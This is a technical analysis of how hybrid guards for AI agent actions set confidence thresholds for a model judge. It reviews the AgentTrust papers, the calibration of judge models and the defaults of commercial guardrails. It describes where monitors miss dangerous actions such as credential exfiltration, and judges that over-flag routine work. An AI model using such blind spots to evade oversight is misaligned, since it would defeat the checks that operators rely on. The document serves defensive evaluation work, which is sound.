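# Setting the confidence threshold in guards that combine fixed rules with a model judge

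## How a guard combines fixed rules, a model judge and a confidence gate

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run shell commands, query databases, install packages and send data over a network. Any of these actions can do damage, so developers often add a guard, a program that checks each action before it runs. A *hybrid guard* combines fixed rules with a second language model, called the *judge*. The rules, mostly text patterns, catch obviously dangerous commands. The judge reads the action and returns a verdict and a confidence, which is the judge's own estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the verdict is to be right.

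Judges also flag a fair amount of harmless work. One remedy is a *confidence gate*, which accepts the judge's verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a *threshold*, τ. The false alarms return if τ is too low, and the judge has no effect if it is too high. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, added such a gate to the second version of a guard for agent actions and found that this version caught more dangerous actions without adding false alarms. But Yang picked τ by hand for each judge, and a new model or provider would need a new value. Yang left automating this choice to future work.

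### One action through the guard

AgentTrust has four possible verdicts, listed here from least to most severe. *Allow* runs the action, *warn* runs it but shows a caution, *review* holds it for a person, and *block* refuses it.

In one of Yang's examples, an agent uses `curl`, a standard program for sending data over a network, to upload anonymised usage metrics to the team's own monitoring server. In the malicious version, the agent uses `curl` to send the user's Amazon cloud credentials to an attacker. A pattern broad enough to match every upload flags both, and one narrow enough to allow the metrics upload probably misses the theft. A rule that names the credentials file, which AgentTrust's rules do cover, would catch this theft but miss the same secrets under another filename.

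A list of approved destinations, the obvious next step, can still let a theft through. In another of Yang's pairs, both uploads go to the organisation's approved storage, but the theft writes to a path there that the attacker controls, so the list would allow it. In the hardest pair, an engineer's agent and a thief's agent both read a stored password with exactly the same command.

No check that sees only the command can separate that last pair, and neither can a judge that sees only the command. A judge helps because it can weigh the command against its context, such as what the user asked for and who owns the destination, but it has to be given those facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example. The guard in Claude Code, a coding agent, now looks up whether the destination of a `git push` (an upload of code) is public, private or trusted, because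 the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

Now run the first pair through a gate with τ at 0.8 (the confidences here are invented). The rules return allow for both uploads. For the theft, the judge returns block with confidence 0.95, which passes the gate, so the final verdict is block. For the metrics, the judge returns warn with confidence 0.60, perhaps because the server's name is unfamiliar. That falls short of τ, so the gate discards it and the rules' allow stands. In pseudocode:

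```
guard(action, context, τ):
    rule_verdict = check_rules(action)
    if rule_verdict is not ALLOW:
        return rule_verdict          # the judge cannot soften it
    judge_verdict, confidence = ask_judge(action, context)
    if the judge failed to answer:
        return REVIEW
    if judge_verdict is stricter than ALLOW and confidence >= τ:
        return judge_verdict
    return ALLOW
```

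In Yang's first *AgentTrust* paper (May 2026), an unreachable judge produces a review verdict with confidence 0.3. This is a sensible default, but a gate at 0.8 would discard the verdict and let the action run, so failures have to bypass the gate.

Many hybrid guards have no confidence threshold. *HASTE* (2026), a paper on hardening agent software against new attacks, gives pseudocode in which rules block prohibited operations, routine ones pass through, and a model labels everything else safe or unsafe. The model's label is final and has no confidence score. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar design in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a fixed sandbox boundary applies first and a separate agent approves or denies requests to cross it.

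### Raising a verdict without ever lowering it

The pseudocode above is *escalate-only*, meaning the judge can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. The rules' verdict therefore sets the minimum strictness, called the *rule floor*.

A cruder design asks the judge and always takes the more severe of the rules' verdict and the judge's. Yang's first version did this, with the open model DeepSeek-V3 judging every action that the rules had not already blocked. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, has the same structure, and its final verdict is the maximum of a floor and the result of its safety checks. This design is also escalate-only, since a maximum cannot be lower than either of its inputs, but it has no confidence gate. Setting τ to zero in the pseudocode gives almost the same guard, except that in Yang's first version the judge also reviewed actions that the rules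 had marked warn.

Without a confidence gate, a low-confidence verdict counts as much as a high-confidence one. DeepSeek-V3 tended to escalate, and it flagged routine commands that the rules had correctly allowed, such as copying files to a staging server. Yang attributes this to missing context about the project rather than bad reasoning.

Some guards let the judge overrule the rules in both directions, so it can clear what they flagged as well as flag what they missed. Cisco's *judge vs regex*, in its DefenseClaw documentation, describes a default mode in which strong pattern matches block immediately and weaker ones go to the judge. Cisco lists a lower false-alarm rate for this mode when the judge is available, which implies that the judge can dismiss a match. However, an attacker who fools the judge can then undo a correct match. Yang's second version also abandons escalate-only for traffic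 unlike anything the rule authors anticipated, and lets the judge lead there.

### Error rates, ranking and calibration

Yang measures two error rates. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign actions that receive any verdict other than allow. The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of dangerous actions (those whose correct verdict is block) that receive allow or warn.

These definitions count a warning on a benign action as a false alarm and a warning on a dangerous action as a miss, because the dangerous action still runs. So a judge that raises a theft from allow to warn does not improve its score, while raising a benign metrics upload from allow to warn adds a false alarm. Other developers count differently. Anthropic, for instance, counts a benign action as a false alarm only if its guard blocks it, so its percentages and Yang's are not directly comparable.

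A guard's *operating point* is the pair of error rates it has at one threshold. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how far apart two points can be in a guard where fixed rules let harmless tools through and a model classifier checks the rest. The classifier's first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones collected from real sessions. A second stage, which reasons at length about whatever the first one flags, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of only 52 dangerous actions. Anthropic added a stage rather than moving a threshold, but moving a threshold also trades one kind of error for the other.

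Researchers use *AUROC* to describe a judge without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The score has to measure danger. If it is instead the judge's confidence in its verdict, an evaluator first has to reverse the scale for allow verdicts, because an allow at 0.95 is a sign of safety.

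A judge with a high AUROC can still be useless at a given threshold. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a judge that checks tool calls for signs of hijacking, without any fixed rules beneath it. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught no attacks at an FPR of 1%. The test set had 97 benign cases, so a single false alarm would have put the FPR at 1.03%, over the limit. One benign case that scores as high as the highest-scoring attack is then enough to bring the catch rate to zero. An earlier version of the page used 500 benign cases, which allows five false alarms at the same limit, and the same model had an AUROC of 0.993 and caught 98.6% of attacks. The two test sets differ in other ways too, but an operator can clearly infer very little from a small change in AUROC about performance at a strict limit.

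*Probability calibration*, a separate property, is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated judge is right in about 80% of the verdicts it gives at confidence 0.8.

A toy example shows why ranking, calibration and the position of the threshold need separate treatment. Suppose a judge flags two benign actions with confidences 0.60 and 0.70, and two thefts with 0.85 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 separates the thefts from the benign actions. A second judge ranks the four actions in the same order but compresses its confidences into the upper half of the scale, giving 0.80, 0.85, 0.925 and 0.975. Both judges have an AUROC of 1 on these cases, but at τ = 0.8 all four of the second judge's flags pass the gate, including the two on benign actions. Raising τ to 0.9 lets only the theft flags through, although the second judge's ranking and calibration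 are unchanged.

Even perfect calibration would not determine where to set the threshold τ. If a confidence of 0.8 means the judge is right four times in five, someone still has to decide whether one wrong verdict in five is acceptable at that confidence level. *Trust or Escalate*, a paper on judges that compare pairs of model answers, likewise uses one technique to improve the confidence estimates and a separate selection step to determine when to trust the verdict.

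### Two equations for the gated guard

Let F be the FPR of the rules alone. Out of 1,000 benign actions the rules flag 1,000 × F, and these stay flagged because the judge cannot soften them. The judge can only do harm among the remaining share, 1 − F. Write a(τ) for the *added false-positive rate*, the share of benign actions allowed by the rules that the gated judge then flags. Then:

**total FPR = F + (1 − F) · a(τ)**

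For dangerous actions, let m be the share that the rules miss, and let r(τ) be the recovered share, the fraction of those misses that the gated judge raises to review or block. The rest stay missed:

**total FNR = m · (1 − r(τ))**

Yang's ungated hybrid provides a worked example. The first test set had 133 benign actions and 129 dangerous ones. Yang's percentages correspond to three false alarms and seven misses for the rules alone, and to twelve false alarms and one miss with the judge added. The judge therefore added nine false alarms among the 130 benign actions that the rules had allowed, so a(τ) is 6.9%. It caught six of the seven dangerous actions that the rules had missed, so r(τ) is 86%. With these values, the equations give Yang's totals, an FPR of 9.0% and an FNR of 0.8%.

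Raising τ never increases a(τ) or r(τ). Both are zero when τ is above 1, so the guard uses only its fixed rules, and both are at their maximum for this judge when τ is zero. Every threshold gives an operating point within this range.

An escalate-only gate therefore can never bring the FPR below F. If the rules interrupt too much harmless work, changing τ will not help, and the rules need fixing. Yang reports that the gated guard held its FPR flat. This means that a(τ) was near zero, so the judge added almost no false alarms to those the rules already raised. If the rules miss a theft and the judge allows it, the guard misses it at every threshold, so the FNR cannot fall below m · (1 − r(0)).

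A good threshold is one where a(τ) has fallen almost to zero while r(τ) is still large. Whether one exists depends on how well the judge ranks the cases that the rules allowed. An AUROC over a whole test set can overstate how well the judge does this, because the set includes blatant attacks that the rules would have stopped.

### Hand-set pass marks in products

AgentTrust's confidence gate uses a hand-picked threshold. Such thresholds are also common in commercial guardrails, though most of those apply to a model judge working alone, and on some scales a high score means safe rather than dangerous.

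LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a feature of a gateway for calling language models, scores each request or response from 0 to 100 and by default blocks anything below 80. The operator can use any chat model as the judge, and the default is the same regardless of the model. If the judge call fails, LiteLLM lets the traffic through. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* has default thresholds of 70 to 75, depending on the judge's job, such as checking user input or tool calls. The operator can choose any model in the workspace. Cloudera's product is closer to a hybrid guard because its *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* puts a pattern and keyword filter before the judges.

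A common confidence threshold is 0.7. OpenAI's example configuration for its tool-call judge uses it with gpt-4.1-mini, and OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check* uses it with gpt-5. Coralogix's *Guardrails prebuilt policies* also defaults to 0.7 for prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads. Cloud APIM's *Prompt injection* check asks a model for a risk score and blocks at 90 out of 100. Lakera lets customers choose the level according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cisco's *Tuning* page bases its cut-offs on severity instead of confidence, with high-severity findings blocked and medium ones raising an alert.

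An operator who copies one of these defaults gets a threshold without the error rates it produces. OpenAI publishes more than most, including AUROC, precision at chosen catch rates and the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate, but its benchmark figures do not include the error rates at a threshold of 0.7.

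## What the hand-set gate did in AgentTrust, and how far its figures reach

Yang published two versions of AgentTrust, in May and June 2026. Version 1 combined the rules with an ungated judge, and accuracy fell. Version 2 added the confidence gate, switched to stronger judges, and limited which verdicts they could change, and accuracy rose. Yang reports no test that separates these three changes, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

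### Version 1: a judge without a gate

Both versions use the same rule floor. A normaliser first rewrites disguised shell commands into plain ones, for example by decoding escaped characters or rejoining commands split by quotation marks. The guard then compares the result with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, which cover areas such as cloud permissions, containers, databases and credential files. The most severe matching rule sets the verdict, and if nothing matches, the verdict is "allow".

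The version 1 prompt has the judge model rate the action for data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep and reversibility. It doesn't define what a confidence of 0.8 should mean, so the same score can mean different things from different models.

On the 300 actions behind the earlier worked example, adding DeepSeek-V3 without a gate cut the FNR from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the FPR from 2.3% to 9.0%. Accuracy, the share of actions that get exactly the right verdict, fell from 95.0% to 88.0%.

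False alarms account for less than half of that fall. The guard went from 285 correct verdicts to 264, a loss of 21, and only nine of those were new false alarms. Dangerous actions cannot have contributed, because a guard that only raises verdicts never undoes a correct block. So on at least twelve of the 38 actions whose correct verdict is warn, the judge raised a correct verdict to review or block.

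The pattern is stronger on a second set of 630 actions. There the ungated judge reduced the number of correct verdicts by 31 (accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.5%), while false alarms rose only from four to nine. At least 26 of the 31 lost verdicts were therefore on warn cases. The 630 set has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones, which contradicts Yang's explanation at the time that safe actions outnumber dangerous ones on both sets.

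Yang also ran a small pilot on the 300 actions, sending the judge only those that the rules had marked warn or review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the extra false alarms. The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with Yang's definition of the FPR. A benign action that the rules marked warn already counts as a false alarm, and a stricter verdict would not add another, so the pilot should have added none. Yang gives no counts that would resolve this.

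The pilot's judge could also never catch a theft that the rules had allowed, the kind of case where a judge is most useful. Yang presents the version 2 gate as the finished form of the same idea, but that gate applies to different actions. In version 2, the judge may raise verdicts that the rules left at "allow".

### Test sets and judges in version 2

Yang tested version 2 on three sets of actions. The first is the same 300 as before, which were also used to set thresholds and rules. The second is the 630, made up of 30 deliberately disguised commands and four larger batches of safe and risky developer work. The third is a new set of 189 more realistic actions, built independently of the rules. In just over half of these, the right verdict depends on the action's purpose, not its wording.

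A second annotator relabelled the 189 actions without seeing the original labels. The new labels agreed with the originals at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yang reports no such check for the other two sets. The larger of them has only 188 benign actions, so a couple of debatable labels would noticeably change its FPR.

The five judges, all given the same prompt, were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek as a deliberately weak baseline. On the 300 and the 630, no judge alone matched the rules' accuracy. The best, Opus, scored 91.0% on the 630 against 95.4% for the rules, which was a good reason to keep the rules and let the judge only add to them.

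Yang gives gated results for the four stronger judges but not for DeepSeek, the only judge with a published result for the ungated combination. So no judge has published results both with and without the gate.

### The gated result on 630 actions

With Sonnet as the gated judge, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 98.3% and the FNR fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the FPR stayed at 2.1%. Yang reports percentages, and the sizes of the groups (188 benign, 98 warn, 344 dangerous) turn them into counts:

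| Guard | Correct verdicts (of 630) | False alarms (of 188) | Misses (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, rules alone | 601 | 4 | 22 |
| Version 1, with ungated DeepSeek | 570 | 9 | 1 |
| Version 2, rules alone | 601 | 4 | 21 |
| Version 2, with gated Sonnet 4.6 | 619 | 4 | 3 |
| Version 2, with gated Haiku 4.5 | 618 | not reported | not reported |
| Version 2, with gated Opus 4.8 | 617 | 4 | 5 |
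| Version 2, with gated GPT-5.5 | 614 | not reported | not reported |

The two rows for the rules alone differ by one miss because Yang re-ran them under a slightly stricter protocol.

By the earlier equations, gated Sonnet had an added false-positive rate of 0 out of 184 and a recovered share of 18 out of 21, or 86%. Results were similar on the smaller set, where gated Opus cut misses from eight to two and the number of false alarms stayed at three.

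Correct verdicts rose by 18 and misses fell by 18, so nearly all the gain came from dangerous actions that the judge raised to block. Raising them only to review would have removed the misses without making the verdicts exactly right. Yang writes at one point that escalation stops at warn or review, but these figures would be impossible under that limit.

Of the two hybrids in the table, ungated DeepSeek missed one dangerous action and raised nine false alarms, while gated Sonnet missed three and raised four. Neither is better on both error rates, but their totals of correct verdicts differ by 49. Most of that gap comes from mistakes that neither rate includes, namely warn cases given the wrong verdict and perhaps a few dangerous actions held for review instead of blocked.

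In version 2, the judge can only change verdicts that the rules left at allow. The rules had already marked at least 94 of the 98 warn cases as warn, so the judge cannot change those verdicts at any value of τ. Much of the improvement over version 1 may therefore come from this restriction rather than from the confidence threshold.

The threshold also had little effect on the Sonnet result. On its own, Sonnet flagged only about two of the 188 benign actions. If the gated test used the same Sonnet verdicts, the combined guard would have raised at most six false alarms even with τ at zero, an FPR of 3.2%, so the gate prevented at most two.

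GPT-5.5 was a much harder test of the gate because, on its own, it flagged nearly a fifth of the benign actions. Yang says in general terms that gating held the FPR on familiar traffic, but the only figure for gated GPT-5.5 on this set is an accuracy of 97.5%. That means 16 wrong verdicts, and we can't tell from the accuracy whether four of them were false alarms or all 16. If all 16 were, the FPR would be 8.5%.

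### On unfamiliar actions the judge takes over

The rules were only 48.1% accurate on the 189 new actions, with an FPR of 22.4% and an FNR of 52.9%. Yang does not list how many actions of each kind the set contains, but the published percentages fit only 58 benign and 87 dangerous actions, which leaves 44 warn cases. The rules therefore raised 13 false alarms and missed 46 dangerous actions.

An escalate-only judge can help with the 46 but cannot change the 13. Yang found that such a guard reached about 78% accuracy on this set, against about 85% for the judge alone. Version 2 therefore lets the judge decide on unfamiliar traffic and treats the rules' verdict as advice.

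More rules did not solve the problem either. Yang wrote an extra set for cloud systems, using development examples of the same kinds of threat. These rules cut the misses from 46 to 29 but left the FPR at 22.4%.

The new policy, which Yang calls "gated-replace", does best with Opus, reaching 85.2% accuracy with one false alarm and four misses. Opus gets exactly the same figures with no gate and no rules. The threshold, whatever its value, had no visible effect, so the 189 actions provide no evidence about how well a confidence gate works.

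A running guard would have to detect unfamiliar traffic before it could switch policies, and Yang does not describe how it would do this. A guard that does not detect the change keeps the rule floor and continues to raise false alarms on more than one in five benign actions.

### How flat is flat?

The 630 actions included 188 benign ones. The rules allowed 184 of these, and gated Sonnet flagged none of those 184. This is a good result, but the true rate of such flags could still be above zero.

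The standard formula for error bars on a percentage, which relies on the central limit theorem, fails in this case. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, it gives an error bar of zero width when a test records no errors. It would therefore put the added false-positive rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

A direct calculation avoids this. If the true added rate is *a*, the chance that 184 independent benign actions produce no new false alarm is (1 − *a*)^184, which falls to 5% when *a* is about 1.6%. So the test rules out only added rates above roughly 1.6% at 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, one of the two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, is two-sided and gives a slightly higher upper limit of about 2%.

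An added rate of 1.6% would mean 16 extra interruptions for every 1,000 benign actions that the rules allow, and would raise the total FPR from 2.1% to about 3.7%. "Held flat" is therefore equally consistent with a gate that adds no false alarms and one that nearly doubles them.

Even 1.6% may be too optimistic, since the calculation treats the 184 actions as independent. Test actions that one author writes in batches tend to resemble each other, and a judge that handles one `git` command well will probably handle the next one well. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, allows for this by grouping all the replies built from one request template when it estimates uncertainty. Yang gives no error bars for the gated results but cautions that the samples are modest.

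In the same paper, Yang replayed 45,000 actions through the guard, and it never blocked a benign one. The replay gives no new information about how the judges would treat a new action, because it reused verdicts they had already given on the test actions.

Yang goes further and describes "never block a benign action" as a guarantee of the design. No guard can enforce that, because it would need to know in advance which actions are benign. The judge can block actions, as the 630 set shows. It blocked no benign action in these tests, but that observed result has the same kind of statistical limit as the FPR.

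The evidence on misses is much stronger. Gated Sonnet caught 18 of the 21 dangerous actions that the rules had missed, and an escalate-only judge cannot create new misses. The Wilson interval for the share caught is wide, from about 65% to 95%, but even the low end would be a large improvement. The ranking of the judges is less certain, because Sonnet and Opus differ by only two misses, and the best and worst of the four gated judges differ by only five correct verdicts out of 630.

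Neither error rate covers the warn cases, which make up 98 of the 630 actions. If the judge raises one of them from allow to block, the guard refuses an action that should have run with a caution. The user would call that a false alarm, but the FPR does not change. The damage in this test was small, since the accuracy figures allow a net loss of at most four warn cases. But an operator who tunes τ by watching only the FPR could cause many of these refusals without noticing.

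The 2.9-point rise in accuracy depends on the test set's unusually high share of dangerous actions. More than half of the 630 actions are dangerous, because Yang designed the set to test blocking. The gated judge corrected about 5% of the verdicts on dangerous actions. In traffic where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same improvement would add 0.005 percentage points to accuracy, and a rise of 0.006 percentage points in the false-positive rate would cancel it. The changes in the false-positive and false-negative rates are therefore more useful to an operator than the change in accuracy.

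### Was the test set really unseen?

The 630 actions influenced some of the rules, although Yang describes them as "held back from tuning" and states that they played no part in writing the rules or setting the gates. Yang wrote the actions after freezing an early version of the rules, but when an action exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. Yang acknowledges this and does not present the set as a test on completely new material. The rule floor therefore looks better on the 630 than it would on fresh traffic, and the 48.1% on the 189 new actions suggests that the difference could be large.

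The status of the threshold is less clear, because Yang reports the "single best operating point per dataset", which can be read in two ways.

On the more favourable reading, Yang set each judge's τ on the 300 actions, kept it fixed, and then reported whichever judge did best on each set. The statement that the gate was set without the 630 supports this reading. Reporting the best judge on each set still introduces a small bias, because Opus did best on the 300 and Sonnet did best on the 630. An operator has to choose a judge before seeing the test results. One who chose on the 300 would have picked Opus, and should expect its 97.9% accuracy with five misses, not Sonnet's 98.3% with three.

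On the less favourable reading, Yang also picked τ separately for each set. That would undermine the claim about false alarms, because anyone can raise a threshold until the new false alarms in a particular sample disappear. The 1.6% limit would no longer hold either, because it assumes a threshold fixed before anyone looked at the 184 actions.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured how large this kind of bias can be in medical screening when researchers choose a questionnaire's cut-off score and test its accuracy on the same people. With samples of 100, this overstated the share of depressed people the questionnaire caught by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The error shrank to 2.2 points with 500 people and 1.8 with 1,000. The estimated share of healthy people correctly cleared stayed within about a point of the true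 value. A gate tuned to eliminate false alarms could well understate its FPR instead, so only the general size of the effect carries over.

Other developers have avoided the ambiguity by stating how they set their thresholds. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* sets its threshold using 192 legitimate replies reserved for that purpose, allowing at most three alerts among them. The researchers fixed this rule before collecting any data, then counted false alarms on 192 different replies. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security detector for language models, applies one threshold to every dataset, chosen to give the best balance of recall and precision with an FPR of no more than 1%. It also measures how far the threshold would have to move to give the same FPR on each data source separately. Neither system is a hybrid guard with a gated judge, but Yang could have reported the gate in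 the same way.

### What is missing from the paper

The most obvious omission is the threshold τ, which Yang does not report for any judge. Without it, even a reader with the same rules and the same version of Sonnet could not reproduce the gated result from the paper.

AgentTrust also includes no threshold sweep, meaning a table or curve of both error rates as τ moves from 0 to 1. Suppose Sonnet's 18 catches all had confidences above 0.9 and its mistaken flags were all below 0.6. Any τ between those values would work, so setting it by hand would be easy. If the catches started at 0.86 and the mistakes reached 0.84, a slight change in the judge could ruin the result. Yang writes that confidence "cleanly separates" the catches from the mistakes for both providers, with a looser gate for the Claude models and a tighter one for GPT-5.5, but shows no confidence scores or calibration curves for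 the judges.

Yang acknowledges that "a deployment on a new model or provider would need to re-tune" the hand-set gate. Yang also stresses that all the results come from curated sets, where the mix of actions differs from that of live traffic and no attacker is adapting to the guard.

Version 2 may need its threshold re-tuned even if the operator never changes the model, because the guard learns as it runs. It turns some of the judge's verdicts into new rules and stores others as precedents for the judge to read, provided that two judges agree on them. In the replay, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%, and the judge's accuracy on cases that depend on intent rose from 71% to 80%. This learning changes which actions reach the gate and what prompt the judge reads when it scores them. Yang did not test whether a threshold chosen on the first day still suits the guard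 a few months later.

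## Why a threshold that suits one judge fails with another

If an operator replaces the judge but keeps τ at 0.8, the gate may admit nearly every flag or hardly any. The new judge can differ from the old one in four ways, and changing τ does not correct for all of them.

| How the new judge differs | Does a new threshold fix it? |
|---|---|
| Its confidences are shifted or stretched | Yes |
| It uses only a few round numbers | Partly, because some error rates stay out of reach |
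| Its confidence hardly separates right verdicts from wrong ones | No |
| It flags more of the ambiguous actions | Only if it is less confident in its mistaken flags |

Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions or judge text. Only Yang's figures come from judges of agent actions.

### A shifted or stretched scale

The threshold is easiest to adjust when the new judge ranks actions in the same order as the old one but gives them different confidences. If a strictly increasing function g turns each old confidence c into the new one, g(c), then c ≥ τ exactly when g(c) ≥ g(τ), so a threshold of g(τ) admits the same verdicts as before. The second judge in the earlier toy example had g(c) = 0.5 + 0.5c, which turns a threshold of 0.8 into 0.9.

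Real models differ a lot in how they use the scale. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic and facts that a model could only guess. The calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Opus was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on most. Models from the same provider can also differ widely, as Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of only 9 points.

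In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Hsiao tested up to 18 models on three benchmarks as judges, a role closer to that of a guard. To compare calibration, Hsiao had ten large proprietary models decide whether a source document fully supported each of 2,700 claims. The models answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt defined the scale; for example, 70 to 84 meant good evidence with minor ambiguity.

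The ten models were about equally good at the task, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on true claims and on false ones) between 80.6% and 83.3%. But their calibration errors ranged from 8.0 points for GPT-4o to 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Defining the numbers in the prompt, though sensible, doesn't put every judge on the same scale.

A confidence threshold can still work when the judge is overconfident. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the correct legal holding from a list. When the list contained no correct answer, the model still chose one of the options 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Discarding every answer with confidence below 0.90 nevertheless reduced the wrong picks to about the same level as using a specialised model to veto answers. A threshold of 0.8 would presumably have let most of them through. The researchers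 note that finding the right threshold takes labelled data.

Purpose-built guard models can have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers of unsafe text but gave unreliable probabilities.

### Scores that bunch on round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) put about 3,100 questions to six models and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the scores. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 for 42% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68%.

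With scores like GPT-5.2's, raising τ from 0.95 to 0.96 would discard 42% of all verdicts, as would using > instead of ≥ at τ = 0.95. With scores like Gemini 3.1 Pro's, a threshold of 1 would still admit two-thirds of all verdicts. Gemini was right in only 79% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100.

Bunching also limits which error rates an operator can choose. A judge that uses K different confidence values offers at most K + 1 operating points, including the one where the gate rejects everything. Suppose the rules allow 1,000 benign actions and the judge wrongly flags 30 of them, six with confidence below 0.95, 20 at exactly 0.95 and four above. A threshold of 0.95 adds 24 false alarms, or 2.4%. The next higher threshold adds four, or 0.4%. An operator who can tolerate 1% has to settle for 0.4% and lose every theft that the judge caught at exactly 0.95.

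Hsiao measured how evenly the ten models spread their scores and found that some bunched them much more than others. Under the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were about as concentrated as if it had spread them evenly over one-fifth of the scale, compared with two-thirds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who switched from Sonnet to Gemini would therefore need a new threshold and have far fewer useful thresholds to choose from.

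Dai and Wang found that asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 gave more informative scores for every model they tried, although the gains were modest. A scale of 60 to 100 made things worse because the scores stayed near the top of the range. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not remove the habit of giving round scores either. At a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five.

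### Confidence that says little about being right

A threshold can only separate verdicts by how the judge ranks them in confidence. If the judge is as confident in its mistaken flags as in its correct ones, raising the threshold τ removes both at the same rate. Rescaling the confidence scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 350 pairs of answers, each containing a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. They then looked only at verdicts with scores within 5, 10 or 15 points of either end of the scale. Since judges rarely give scores near zero, these ranges are roughly equivalent to thresholds of 95, 90 and 85.

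| Judge | About 95 and above | About 90 and above | About 85 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1% of verdicts, 100% right | 38% of verdicts, 83% right | 74% of verdicts, 69% right |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 25% of verdicts, 86% right | 59% of verdicts, 71% right | 81% of verdicts, 65% right |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% of verdicts, 52% right | 43% of verdicts, 54% right | 74% of verdicts, 48% right |

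At a threshold of about 90, similar shares of GPT-4.1's and Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts pass, but 83% of GPT-4.1's passing verdicts are right, compared with only 54% of Llama's. A stricter threshold makes GPT-4.1 more reliable, although the perfect score in its first column is based on only four verdicts. No threshold in the table raises the share of Llama's passing verdicts that are right much above half. An operator using Llama as the judge needs to switch to a better model or give Llama more context.

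The table above leaves out several models whose scores differ between two of the study's tables. Some models also scored far below the 50% that guessing should give on a choice between two answers, which suggests that the scoring was stricter than marking a single choice right or wrong. That would make the judges look more overconfident than they were.

Newer models also differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measure this by AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, and report 0.88 for GPT-5.2, 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.74 for the small open model Qwen3-30B. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, Flash-Lite's stated confidence had little relationship to its accuracy, so an operator could not fix that judge by raising τ.

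### Are GPT judges trigger-happy?

Judges can also differ in which actions they flag. Even if two judges have identical confidence scales, one may flag an odd-looking upload that the other does not. Raising τ helps with the judge that flags more only if that judge gives its mistaken flags lower confidence than its correct ones.

Yang uses this difference to explain why the threshold depends on the provider. The Claude judges are "well-calibrated" and can use a loose gate, while the GPT judge is "trigger-happy on ambiguous traffic" and needs a tighter one. Yang's results for judges without rules or a gate allow a partial check of this explanation. The percentages are the published false-positive rates, and the counts follow from the number of benign actions in each set.

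| Judge alone | 300 set (133 benign) | 630 set (188 benign) | New 189 set (58 benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.8% (9) | 0.0% (0) | 0.0% (0) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% (4) | 1.1% (2) | 0.0% (0) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0% (0) | 1.6% (3) | 1.7% (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% (4) | 19.7% (37) | 6.9% (4) |
| DeepSeek | 5.3% (7) | 1.6% (3) | 31.0% (18) |

GPT-5.5 clearly flagged benign actions too readily on the 630 set. But on the 300 set it raised the same number of false alarms as Sonnet and fewer than half as many as Haiku. Its false-alarm rate on the 189 set was also higher than any Claude judge's, but that set has only 58 benign actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

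Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with nine false alarms among the first 133 benign actions and none among the other 246. If Haiku flagged each benign action independently and with equal probability, the chance of all nine false alarms being in the first set would be about 1 in 15,000. The lowest of DeepSeek's three false-positive rates was on the 630 set, but it flagged almost a third of the benign actions in the 189 set. So the false-positive rate depends on the combination of judge and traffic, and GPT-5.5 is not "trigger-happy" on every kind of traffic.

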